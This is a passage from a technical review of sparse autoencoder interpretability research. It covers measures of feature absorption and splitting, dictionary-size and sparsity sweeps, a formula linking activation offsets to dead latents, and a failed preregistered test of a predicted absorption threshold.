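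Chanin and colleagues defend these cut-offs in much the same way as the one for splitting. Absorbing latents usually have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15, so any cut-off between 0 and 0.05 should give nearly the same result. They consider any cut-off from 0.5 to 3.0 suitable for the lead. In the "short" example, the leading effect was above 6 and all others were well below 0.5. They wanted to prove that absorption exists, so they chose a strict test that probably undercounts it.

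The requirement that the main latents be completely silent is a bigger problem for sweeps. In a toy experiment with known features, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, and the main latent often fired weakly instead of switching off. The table shows three inputs that also contain the specific feature. The third column assumes accurate reconstruction, and the last applies only the silence requirement.

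| Strength of the general feature | Activation of its main latent | Share supplied by the specific latent | Counted as absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 78% | no |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 87% | no |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 100% | yes |

The specific latent takes over gradually, but each case is counted only as a yes or a no, so the count jumps. The Gemma Scope SAEs may sharpen the jump further because they use JumpReLU, which removes weak activations.

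### A continuous score with one cut-off left

Karvonen and colleagues replaced this count with a score that includes partial absorption. For each word, they calculate how much every active latent contributes to the probe direction, which is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the probe direction. If A is the total from the absorbing latents and B is the total from the main ones, then

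absorption score = A / (A + B).

For the three inputs in the toy experiment, this gives 0.78, 0.87 and 1. The score is zero for a word if the main latents supply all of the probe direction in the activation vector. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. The score doesn't use the effect on the model's output, so it also works in later layers. The older rate fails after about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

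The score isn't fully continuous, because it uses the 0.03 cut-off to decide which latents are main ones. Suppose the main latent contributes 0.6 of the probe direction, a second latent 0.3 and all others 0.1. If the second latent raises F1 by 0.029, it counts as absorbing and the score for the word is 0.4. If it raises F1 by 0.031, it becomes a main latent and the score drops to 0.1. A sweep could therefore show a sudden fall in absorption where the count of splits goes up, although the dictionary has barely changed. Recalculating the score with only one main latent per letter would reveal this.

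### What the sweeps found

Absorption generally increases with dictionary size and decreases with L0. Chanin and colleagues found both trends in Gemma Scope, and also found more splitting at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse in every design they tested as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents. It got only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, which keeps some latents general. The trend continued in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents.

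Larger dictionaries did better on other measures. Reconstruction improved, and a language model predicted more accurately from a short description when a latent would activate. A latent for "short" is easier to describe than one for all words that begin with S, so individual latents can become clearer while the general ones fail to activate on more of the inputs they should cover.

The best L0 varies by letter. Averaged over the alphabet, F1 for the best first-letter latents was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But for rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0 tested, while for others it was highest at 30 to 50. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a single optimal L0 from the average.

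Neither study reports a sudden change with dictionary size. However, each tested only two or three sizes, which is enough to establish a trend but too few to show the shape of the curve, so neither could have measured a sudden change well.

### What else changes with dictionary size

A width sweep has to hold either λ or L0 fixed, and each choice creates a problem. If λ is fixed, L0 can change as latents are added. L0 stayed within a fairly narrow range in Bussmann and Leask's series, but it still rose from 35 at 768 latents to 44 at 6,144, so some of the improvement in reconstruction came from having more active latents.

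Holding L0 fixed avoids this, but the best L0 may depend on dictionary size. In the artificial data described earlier, the best L0 was about 7.6 for 25 latents and 11 for 50. An L0 of 8 would be close to the best value for the smaller dictionary and well below it for the larger one, so the larger dictionary could look worse just because its L0 was too low.

A third option is to raise L0 in proportion to dictionary size, as Cao and colleagues did when comparing SAEs with about 6,000, 24,000 and 49,000 latents. Absorption tends to rise with width and fall with L0, so the two effects can cancel and produce a flat curve even when width has an effect. The cleanest design is a grid that varies both, with a separate width curve for each L0.

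Training data is another confound. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, but larger dictionaries reach rarer features, which have fewer examples. For instance, if the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as 1/i^1.5, the 65,000th feature is about eight times rarer than the 16,000th, so the last latents in the larger dictionary need about eight times as much text to get the same number of examples. In SAEs with 16,000 latents, most scores had nearly levelled off by 50 million tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues caution that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

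The spacing of the grid also matters. Going from 16,000 to 65,000 latents adds 49,000 at once, so thousands of splits can happen between two neighbouring points. The larger SAE is also trained from scratch. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds can share fewer than half of their latents, so a latent that disappears at the next size might also have disappeared with a new seed.

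Growing one dictionary would remove much of this variation. The researcher could add a few hundred latents to a trained SAE, continue training, measure every latent, and repeat. A control run with the same extra training but no new latents would separate the effect of size from that of training.

### Why a general latent develops gaps

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss when one feature appears only together with another. Suppose a general feature appears alone with probability p₁ and together with a specific feature with probability p₁₂. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The specific latent takes on a share δ of the general direction, and the general latent's activation falls by δ when both features are present. Reconstruction stays perfect, and the average activity of the two latents is

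p₁₂(2 − δ) + p₁.

This falls steadily as δ rises, so complete absorption is best for any positive penalty. There is no threshold in λ here, although a model described later predicts a critical penalty.

In the proof, the specific latent's decoder direction can get longer as it absorbs more, but many SAEs fix that length at 1. With a fixed length, complete absorption reduces the activity when both features are present from 2 to √2, rather than to 1. For p₁ = 0.20 and p₁₂ = 0.05, the average activity then falls from 0.30 to 0.27, rather than to 0.25. Absorption still lowers the average activity at every δ.

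The toy experiments fit the proof. With four independent features and four latents, the SAE learned every feature correctly. When one feature instead appeared only with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction, even with a λ of only 0.00003.

Dictionary size matters because an SAE can't absorb a general feature into a latent for a specific word, such as "short", until it has that latent. As the dictionary grows, more words get their own latents, and each can absorb part of a general feature. Many small changes like this would make the average absorption rate rise smoothly.

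In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives splitting and absorption from the condition that no latent in an optimal dictionary activates only when another latent is active. A dictionary with "dog" and "labrador" latents violates this condition because every labrador is a dog. Removing the overlap fixes this, either by splitting "dog" into separate breeds or by narrowing it to "any dog except a labrador", which is absorption. The theory assumes an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for every input, which real SAEs only approximate.

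Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found none that failed the pairwise test on the kind of text used for training. However, a rare latent can pass this test if it activates clearly just once in a large dataset while the more general latent is off, so the result doesn't rule out latents that are nested in practice.

### When one more latent helps

Dorrell also works out when adding a latent lowers the loss. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the total activity, and the SAE's error on some input has length r. A new latent that points along this error and activates with strength a changes the loss on that input by

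(r − a)² + 2λa − r² = a² − 2a(r − λ).

For small a, this is negative whenever r is larger than λ. An extra latent can therefore help as long as at least one input has an error larger than λ. The threshold is sharp for each input, but errors vary between inputs, so the share of inputs with errors above λ would normally change gradually across a sweep.

If the dictionary can grow without limit, splitting stops only when every important direction in the data has its own latent. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. A sweep on this data should show a real kink at four latents, since any more are useless. In a language model, nearly every context produces a slightly different activation vector, so the equivalent kink is probably far beyond any practical dictionary size.

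### Features with more than one dimension

A network may represent some concepts with a plane or a larger space instead of a single direction. Days of the week, for example, can form a circle. In Bussmann and Leask's GPT-2 series, the smallest SAE had one latent for weekdays, and the SAE with 49,152 latents had one for each day.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents such a feature needs. If the feature has d dimensions and strength t, and only k latents can be active for it at once, then keeping the error below ε takes at least

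C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where k is less than d and C doesn't depend on ε. Suppose the error must stay within 10% of the strength and only one latent can be active. A circle then needs 16 directions even if activations can be negative, and a sphere needs at least 200. If k is at least d, d latents are enough and the error is zero.

They call this a phase transition, but its control parameter is k, the number of latents that can be active together for one feature. Changing dictionary size doesn't directly change this integer. At a fixed k below d, the number of latents needed rises smoothly as the allowed error shrinks.

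Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that an L1 penalty favours fragmentation. When two perpendicular latents represent a circle, a point halfway between them needs about 1.41 times as much total activity as it would with its own latent, so adding a third latent in that direction lowers the loss. They argue that repeating this leads to about (t/λ)^(d−1) latents for a single feature.

The theorem does not show that training will rotate an unused latent to the helpful direction. As the latent rotates toward that direction, the loss stays exactly the same until the latent reaches a critical angle, so the gradient does not move it over that range. Past the critical angle, the guaranteed reduction in loss grows gradually from zero, with the square of the distance beyond a threshold.

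Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE whose units are small blocks of directions. On one layer of GPT-2, its average absorption was 4.6%, compared with 11.4% for a TopK SAE trained on the same data. The blocks may have reduced absorption, but this SAE also has fewer units than an ordinary one of the same total width, and smaller dictionaries tend to absorb less.

### Smooth scaling from abrupt steps

The reconstruction loss of SAEs tends to fall as a power of dictionary size, a pattern known as a scaling law. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain how such a smooth curve can arise from abrupt changes. Their model treats training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If feature *i* appears with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is

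Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), summed over all features.

For a one-dimensional feature that is either present or absent, L is 1 without a latent and λ with one, and additional latents don't reduce it further. The best dictionary of M latents therefore learns the M most common features. If pᵢ falls as i^(−(1+α)), the part of the loss that more latents could remove falls as M^(−α). Each feature's loss drops in a single step, but the steps occur at different dictionary sizes, so the total loss has no visible break.

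A feature manifold, such as the circle of weekdays, can keep taking up latents as the dictionary grows. If every feature's loss falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents representing it, then the number of features learned grows in proportion to M when β > α. When β < α, it grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent new features shrinks toward zero. In one simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

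The boundary at β = α is sharp only for infinitely large dictionaries, and a width sweep cannot cross it because α and β depend on the data and the SAE design. In a sweep, the manifold's share of latents would grow slowly with dictionary size. For example, suppose there is one manifold, which is also the most common feature, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If each new latent goes to the feature where it reduces the loss most, the manifold gets about 45% of latents when the total number of latents, M, is 180, 57% at 2,300, 67% at 31,000 and 77% at 430,000.

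We don't know whether real SAEs do this. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off with fewer latents. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem assumes a fixed strength, so it covers the fixed-radius case better.

The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent activates when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If the threshold is low enough for the latent to activate on even one point at radius 0.5, the latent also activates on every point at radius 2 within 75 degrees of its preferred direction, so it can't specialise in a narrow slice of the circle. If real features vary this much in strength, manifolds may use up few latents.

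### One split or many

In Bussmann and Leask's series, the total error is of little use for locating individual splits. Each doubling of the dictionary lowered the error, by 18% at first and by about 5% at the end, with no sudden drop at any size. Somewhere in that range, separate latents for each day replaced the weekday latent. The error curve would look much the same whether this happened as the dictionary grew by a few hundred latents or over several doublings.

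Scores for individual concepts would distinguish these cases. For each of the 26 letters, a researcher could plot the F1 gain from a second latent against dictionary size, then shift the curves so that they all cross 0.03 at the same point. If letters split abruptly but at different sizes, the shifted curves would line up as a steep step, even though the average over letters rises slowly. The shifted curves would rise gradually if each letter splits gradually.

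Chanin and colleagues argue that any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.05 works, which weakly suggests that splits are abrupt. If this holds for every letter at every size, very few letters are ever observed partway through a split. They illustrate it with two letters in one SAE, so the full distribution of gains across closely spaced sizes would be much better evidence. If most letters split at nearly the same size, the average would jump too, and it would then be worth testing whether the jump gets sharper in larger systems.

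## Dead latents: an abrupt change explained by a smooth formula

A dictionary-size sweep compares SAEs by their total number of latents, but in some SAEs most latents are dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The share ranged from under 20% to over 80% across the layers of ESM3, another protein model.

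Simon and colleagues trace these large differences between similar layers, which could be mistaken for a phase transition, mainly to one property of the activations. They derive a smooth formula that links this property to the share of latents that are dead before training starts.

### A constant offset

At some layers, a few entries of the activation vector are large and almost the same for every input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of 0.01 on the large entry receives a constant +10 from it, and one with a weight of −0.01 receives −10. The other entries typically change the total by only about 1, so the first latent is active on every input and the second is never active.

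In general, if w is a latent's encoder direction and μ is the average activation vector, the encoder's value for an input x is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first term is a fixed shift and the second is a signal that varies with the input. Simon and colleagues compare their sizes with

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry and the bars denote a vector's length. GPT-2 has a γ below 1 at the layer they use as an example, and AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15.

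### Two death rates

Encoder directions start out random, so in d dimensions the shifts across latents follow a bell curve with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, and each latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.

A latent is dead under ReLU if its shift is so negative that no signal brings the total above zero. Among N test inputs, the expected number with a signal more than C standard deviations above average is N(1 − Φ(C)), where Φ(z) is again the share of a bell curve below z. This number equals 1 at C = 4.26 when N is 100,000. A latent with a shift below −C‖σ‖/√d will therefore probably never activate. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of such latents:

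Φ(−C/γ).

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the top k on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that nearly the same k latents win every time. The bar is then the shift that only a fraction k/M of latents exceed, which is t standard deviations above average. For k = 64 and M = 8,192, t is 2.42. Replacing zero with this bar gives

Φ(t − C/γ).

| γ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
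|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead under ReLU | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 39% |
| Dead under TopK | 3% | 34% | 61% | 84% | 94% | 98% |

The share of dead latents levels off at 50% for ReLU because half of all random directions point away from μ. For TopK, it approaches 99.2%, which leaves 64 live latents.

The TopK formula closely matches artificial data only when γ is above about 3. Below that, the signals can change the ranking, so the threshold differs between inputs. The predicted death rate already reaches 84% by γ = 3, so most of the steep rise lies where the formula is least accurate. The formula therefore predicts the high death rates at large γ more reliably than the exact shape of the rise.

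### Steep but smooth

According to the TopK formula, the share of dead latents rises from 10% to 90% as γ goes from 1.15 to 3.7. The artificial data cover γ from about 1 to 50, so on a linear axis this rise would take up only a twentieth of the width and look like a jump.

Each latent has its own threshold. A latent whose direction is perpendicular to μ dies when γ passes 1.8. One whose shift is one standard deviation above average survives until γ = 3, and one whose shift is two standard deviations above average survives until γ = 10. Because the thresholds are spread out, the share of dead latents changes smoothly.

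The curve also passes the size test for a crossover. The dimension d cancels out of both formulas because the shift and the signal shrink at the same rate as d grows. If M and k grow in proportion, t stays the same, so the curve does too.

If the dictionary grows while k stays at 64, the climb gets sharper, but only slowly. The ratio of γ at 90% to γ at 10% falls from 3.3 with 8,192 latents to 2 with a million. This is another reason to increase k along with M.

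### Tests on real networks

Simon and colleagues measured γ and the initial death rates at 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation with γ was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths. These correlations show that death rates rise with γ, but they don't measure the shape of the rise, since any curve that always increases has a rank correlation of 1.

The match with the curve itself is better evidence, because the formulas have no fitted constants. Most layers fall close to the ReLU curve. Some layers of ESM3 and a related model had 5–15% fewer dead latents than predicted, because their signals have heavier tails than a bell curve. At one ESM3 layer, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.3 for a bell curve. With C = 8, the predicted rate at γ = 10 drops from 34% to 21%, so heavy tails can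 explain a gap of this size.

The result also depends on how γ, the horizontal axis, is calculated. Simon and colleagues first rescaled every activation vector to a common size. Without this step, the correlation between γ and dead latents across the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, so layers with a higher γ seemed to have fewer dead latents. The rescaling is well justified because multiplying an activation vector by a constant doesn't change which latents rank highest.

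The most convincing test is to remove the offset by mean-centering, which subtracts the average activation from every input or, equivalently, starts the SAE's bias at that average. Mean-centering cut the initial death rate from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. The choice of average matters because a few extreme tokens can distort the ordinary mean. At one layer of the smaller DINOv3-B, centering on the mean raised the rate from 58% to 92%, while centering on the geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values, lowered it to zero.

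Even with centering, 73% of latents on Evo1, a genomic model, were dead at the start of training and about 58% were dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 directions in Evo1's activations hold 99% of the variance, so TopK always selects the latents that align with those directions. When Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance across directions, the death rate fell steadily to zero.

Latents can also die during training. In a ReLU SAE that started with no dead latents, about 80% died with a sparsity penalty of 0.1. The penalties in this sweep were ten times apart, which is too coarse to show whether deaths begin suddenly as the penalty increases.

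Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead attribute dead latents to the L1 penalty. They argue that when dictionary directions overlap, the penalty makes the ideal activations too unstable for a simple encoder to learn. In their artificial data, all SAE designs worked reasonably well when the feature directions were unrelated, but TopK SAEs lost over 95% of their latents when the directions shared a large common component.

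TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the penalty cannot have directly caused those deaths. The common component may also have created an offset. If the 16 features in each input are positive and similar in strength, γ would be about 12, and Simon and colleagues' formula would predict that 96% of latents start dead. Subtracting the mean from the same data and retraining would show how much of the effect remains.

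### Why latents revive together

During training, the number of dead latents can fall steeply after a long delay. On artificial data with γ = 20, most latents whose activations had been too small for TopK to select revived around step 100,000. A dead latent's encoder weights receive no gradient, so it can revive only if something else changes.

At first, the latents aligned with μ are active on every input and learn to reconstruct μ. Their decoder directions have a fixed length, so their activations grow, which raises the activation that other latents need to enter the top k. Once the aligned latents reconstruct μ almost completely, their activations shrink and this threshold drops sharply. Many excluded latents then enter the top k at about the same time.

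This drop is a better candidate for a phase transition than the initial death rate, because the latents all have the same threshold and a large share of them switch together. But Simon and colleagues did not test whether the drop gets sharper in larger systems. It is also steeper at higher learning rates, so part of the abruptness comes from how far the weights move in each step. Replotting the drop against the distance the weights have travelled, as Chen and colleagues did for grammar learning, would help separate the effect of step size from a real transition.

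Latents that ReLU keeps at zero revive much more slowly. They can revive only as the SAE's bias learns μ, which removes the offset. With γ at 5 or below, the bias learned about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. With γ at 30 or above, it had learned only 50–70% after 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, these latents never revived.

The total number of dead latents can hide both processes. As the bar collapses, some live latents fall below zero and die. At γ = 30, the share of latents dead under TopK fell by 32 percentage points while the share dead under ReLU rose by 31, so the total barely changed.

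The initial death rate depends only on the ratio γ, but recovery also depends on the absolute size of μ. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents started dead on each. But μ is 160 times as long in AlphaFold3, and after the same amount of training, 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83% on the ESM3 layer.

### How long to wait before calling a latent dead

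Both formulas depend on the length of the evaluation window through C. At γ = 5, the predicted ReLU death rate is 27% with a window of 1,000 inputs, 20% with 100,000 and 17% with a million. With an unlimited window it would be zero, because a bell curve has no upper limit and every latent would eventually activate on some input.

Simon and colleagues found that in practice the rate levelled off by about 100,000 inputs on several kinds of network, and they used that window for their evaluations. That window is a hundredth the size of the 10-million-token window mentioned earlier.

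The choice of window matters most for very rare latents. A latent that activates at random on one in a million inputs has a 90% chance of counting as dead with a window of 100,000 inputs, a 37% chance with a window of a million, and almost no chance with 10 million. Because the dead label depends on a cutoff, the count of dead latents can jump even if latents become rarer only gradually across a sweep.

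Something like this may happen in *SynthSAEBench*, which uses a window of a million samples. BatchTopK SAEs, and especially Matryoshka SAEs, had more dead latents at the lowest L0 tested, 15. But these latents still activated occasionally. Repeating the count with windows ten times shorter and longer would show whether the increase starts at the same L0 each time. A histogram of how often each latent activates would be even more informative.

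The rare latents were still a problem, because *SynthSAEBench* attributes the poor results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to them. A drop in another quality score can therefore be a side effect of dead latents, so researchers should plot that score and the number of dead latents together.

### Auxiliary losses

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. With them, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents. One countermeasure was to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The other was an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. If e is the main reconstruction error and ê is the reconstruction of e from the dead latents with the highest encoder values (typically 512 of them), the training loss becomes

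‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

where α is typically 1/32. The SAEs also started with their bias at the geometric median of the activations, so mean-centering may deserve some of the credit.

The auxiliary loss cannot replace centering when γ is high. It applies ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative encoder values still get no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly prevents new deaths while the bar collapses. This helps when γ is between 10 and 20, but much less at 30 or above, where most of the latents that stay dead died at the start of training.

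Recent SAEs with an auxiliary loss often have very few dead latents. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to medical search. On one set of text embeddings, 29% of its latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. Adding an auxiliary loss reduced the share at k = 64 to 0.4%.

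### Dead latents in a sweep

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained TopK SAEs on the output of an attention layer in Llama 3.1 8B. With 32,768 latents, no auxiliary loss and three seeds per setting, the dead share was:

| L0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 62% | 49% | 37% | 27% | 19% |

The standard deviation between seeds was about half a percentage point or less, so the gradual decline is not an average of good and bad runs.

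With the auxiliary loss, the trend reversed: the number of dead latents rose from 37 at L0 = 40 to 115 at L0 = 70, still under 0.4% of the dictionary. Reviving almost half of the dictionary at L0 = 50 reduced the reconstruction error by only 3%, so a low death rate does not guarantee that the revived latents are useful.

The death rate also rises gradually with dictionary size. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on two kinds of activations from the same layer, the attention output and the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

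| Latents in the dictionary | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, L0 = 32 | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| Attention output, L0 = 64 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| Attention output, L0 = 128 | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| Residual stream, L0 = 32 | 27% | 46% | 61% |

Three sizes are too few to rule out a jump between them, but each doubling had a similar effect. The 55% at L0 = 64 does not fit the finer sweep, where the rate was 37% at L0 = 60 and 27% at L0 = 70 for the same layer and dictionary size. Some other difference between the two sets of runs seems to have affected the rate more than doubling the dictionary size did.

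Wang and colleagues link the high rates of dead latents to the narrow range of directions in attention outputs, a milder version of the problem in Evo1. They consider the causal mechanism unresolved. However, when they initialized the latents within the directions along which the outputs vary most, only 4 of 32,768 were dead at L0 = 50, which suggests that the range of directions matters.

The amount of training can also distort a sweep. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that SAEs with a lower k take much longer to revive their dead latents, and some of the sparsest never finished reviving them. If every SAE gets the same amount of training, the death rate could therefore rise steeply below some k just because training stopped too early, as in the grokking sweeps.

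When a large share of latents is dead, the dictionary size M on a sweep's horizontal axis overstates the number of working latents. For attention outputs at L0 = 32, the number of live latents grew only from about 5,100 to 6,600 and then 8,400 as the dictionary quadrupled. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. Plotting results against the number of live latents as well as M would help distinguish a shortage of features from a shortage of working latents.

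## Feature absorption: a threshold predicted by formula

Simon and colleagues' formula explains an apparent jump in dead latents as a smooth curve, but Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for feature absorption that predicts a sharp threshold in the sparsity penalty. They tested it with HiPACE, a protocol that compares an SAE's decoder directions with families of related words, such as "fruit" and its members "apple", "banana" and "pear".

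Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a general latent replaces specific ones, as when one "fruit" latent replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Chanin and colleagues use it for the reverse, where a specific latent takes over a general direction. The absorption scores described earlier measure gaps in a general latent, so they can't confirm or refute the HiPACE formula.

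### The critical penalty

The formula assumes artificial data in which each family has K children. The direction for child *i* is v + αrᵢ. All the children share the parent direction v, while the residual rᵢ belongs to one child only. These vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so α sets how much the children differ. If k children are present, the activation vector is

x = kv + α Σ rᵢ, summed over the children present.

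The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs x perfectly with k active latents, at a cost of λk. An SAE with a single latent for the parent can reconstruct kv but misses the residuals. Each missing residual adds α² to the error, so the cost is α²k + λ. The two costs are equal when

λ = α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the critical penalty is 0.5 with two children present, 0.375 with three and about 0.31 with five. With only one child present, the parent latent never gives a lower loss than the child latent, because it adds the same penalty λ and leaves an error.

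The threshold depends on each active latent adding a fixed penalty. An L1 penalty is instead proportional to total activity, which is k for the parent latent and 1.12k for the child latents when α is 0.5. Switching to the parent reduces total activity so little that it is worthwhile only at penalties above 2.

The proof by Chanin and colleagues and the theory by Dorrell both imply that absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, has no critical L1 penalty when one feature appears only with another. The penalty can matter when the overlap is imperfect. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. When both features were present, the general latent fired at 0.61 with λ = 0.005 but did not fire with λ = 0.02. There were no runs between these values, so the change could be sudden or gradual.

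Similar changes occur in language models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares general and specific latents at three sparsity levels. The chance that the general latent fires when the specific one does rose from 0.41 to 0.91 as L0 increased to 160. A related measure in the paper counts a hierarchy as present if the general latent fires on at least half of the specific concept's tokens, so a gradual rise could look like a hierarchy suddenly appearing.

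### When the number of children varies

In HiPACE's artificial data, each child is present independently with probability p, so k varies between inputs and each k has its own threshold. Suppose a family has eight children, p is 0.3 and α is 0.5. Among inputs with at least two children, the numbers are:

| Children present (k) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical penalty | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.30 or less |
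| Share of inputs | 40% | 34% | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| Share that favour the parent once λ passes this value | 100% | 60% | 26% | 8% | 2% |

As λ rises, the share of inputs that favour the parent increases in steps, from 2% at 0.30 to 100% at 0.50. Zhang and colleagues define the onset of absorption as the point where this share reaches 50%, but that cutoff is a convention. In this example, a 25% cutoff would put the onset at 0.333 and a 75% cutoff would put it at 0.50.

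The predicted 50% point comes from putting the most common k into the formula. Here the most common k is 2, which gives 0.50, but the share passes 50% at 0.375. The median k would give the right answer.

The steps also depend on the SAE being able to use whichever option has the lower loss for each input, which requires latents for both the parent and the children. If the SAE must use one option for every input, there is a single sharp threshold at λ = 0.41, where the two options' average losses are equal, counting inputs with one child too. The same data can therefore give a threshold of 0.375, 0.41 or 0.50, depending on the definition.

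### Dictionaries that mix the two options

As in the toy model of superposition, the crossing proves a jump only if no other solution has a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues considered a mixed dictionary, with latents for the parent and some of the residuals. Once the parent latent is active, adding a residual latent adds λ to the loss and removes α² of error, so it lowers the loss only if λ is below α². But at such low penalties, separate child latents have an even lower loss. With a fixed k, the mixture therefore never has a lower loss than both pure options.

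Latents for combinations of children can achieve a lower loss than either the parent latent or the child latents. Suppose a family has four children, exactly two are present in each input, and α is 0.5. At the critical penalty of 0.5, the parent latent and the child latents both give a loss of 1.0. A dictionary could instead use its four latents for four of the six possible pairs. It then reconstructs two-thirds of the inputs perfectly with one active latent, and its average loss is only 0.66. At low penalties, it can reduce its loss on the other inputs by combining two pair latents at half strength, which leaves an error of 0.25. This dictionary therefore has a lower loss than the child latents once λ exceeds 0.125, a quarter of the value from the formula.

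This is the red-triangle problem from the discussion of feature splitting. The number of combinations grows quickly with family size, so a small dictionary can cover only a few of them. But a large SAE could pass through several intermediate dictionaries as λ rises, which would replace one large jump with several smaller ones.

Matryoshka SAEs might have a cleaner threshold, with all inputs switching at the same λ. If their nested training ensures that one latent learns the parent, the remaining decision is whether to add residual latents, and the critical penalty is α² for every k, or 0.25 in these examples. Zhang and colleagues derive this only by assuming that the first latent learns the parent direction.

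Tang and colleagues prove that training can also stall in absorption patterns, so an SAE could stay in one pattern even after a different one would give a lower loss.

### From calculated costs to trained SAEs

Zhang and colleagues report that the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 cells of a synthetic grid. This test compares the calculated losses of the two options, so it checks the algebra and the rule for choosing k, but it does not show that training finds either option.

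They also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data. TopK has no λ, so they predicted the transition in terms of the number of latents the SAE may use per input. The transition was within one latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 cells. The prediction was off by three for families with 16 children, which they attribute to mixed dictionaries. These results are better evidence about SAEs than the 30 calculated cells, but a tolerance of one latent is generous when the predictions are small whole numbers.

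### The preregistered test that failed

For real activations, Zhang and colleagues used Pythia-160m and a public TopK SAE with 32,768 latents. They took word families from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, and kept 50 with 4 to 10 children each. They preregistered the test, fixing the measure and success criteria in writing before they collected the results.

They estimated α for each family and calculated a critical penalty, using the family size K in place of the number of children present. They then ran the SAE on sentences that each contained one family member and recorded the most active latent for each sentence. A family's absorption score was the share of its sentences that had the family's most common top latent. Families with a lower critical penalty should have higher scores. A rank correlation between the two of −0.6 or lower would count as a pass, and anything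 above −0.3 as a failure.

The correlation was +0.41 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.62), the opposite sign from the prediction. Zhang and colleagues traced this mainly to family size, K. If every child has its own latent and appears equally often, the score is 25% for a family of four and 10% for a family of ten. The factor K/(K − 1) in the predicted penalty also falls, from 1.33 to 1.11. Small families therefore get both a higher score and a higher predicted penalty, which creates a positive correlation even without absorption. After the researchers subtracted the 1/K baseline from the score, the correlations were close to zero.

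Family size may not be the whole explanation. The scores depended on dictionary size but the formula does not, which suggests that the theory may not fully apply to real SAEs. Zhang and colleagues had committed to publishing a replication on the larger Pythia-410m whatever the result, and it also failed, with a correlation of +0.49.

### Held-out families and randomised controls

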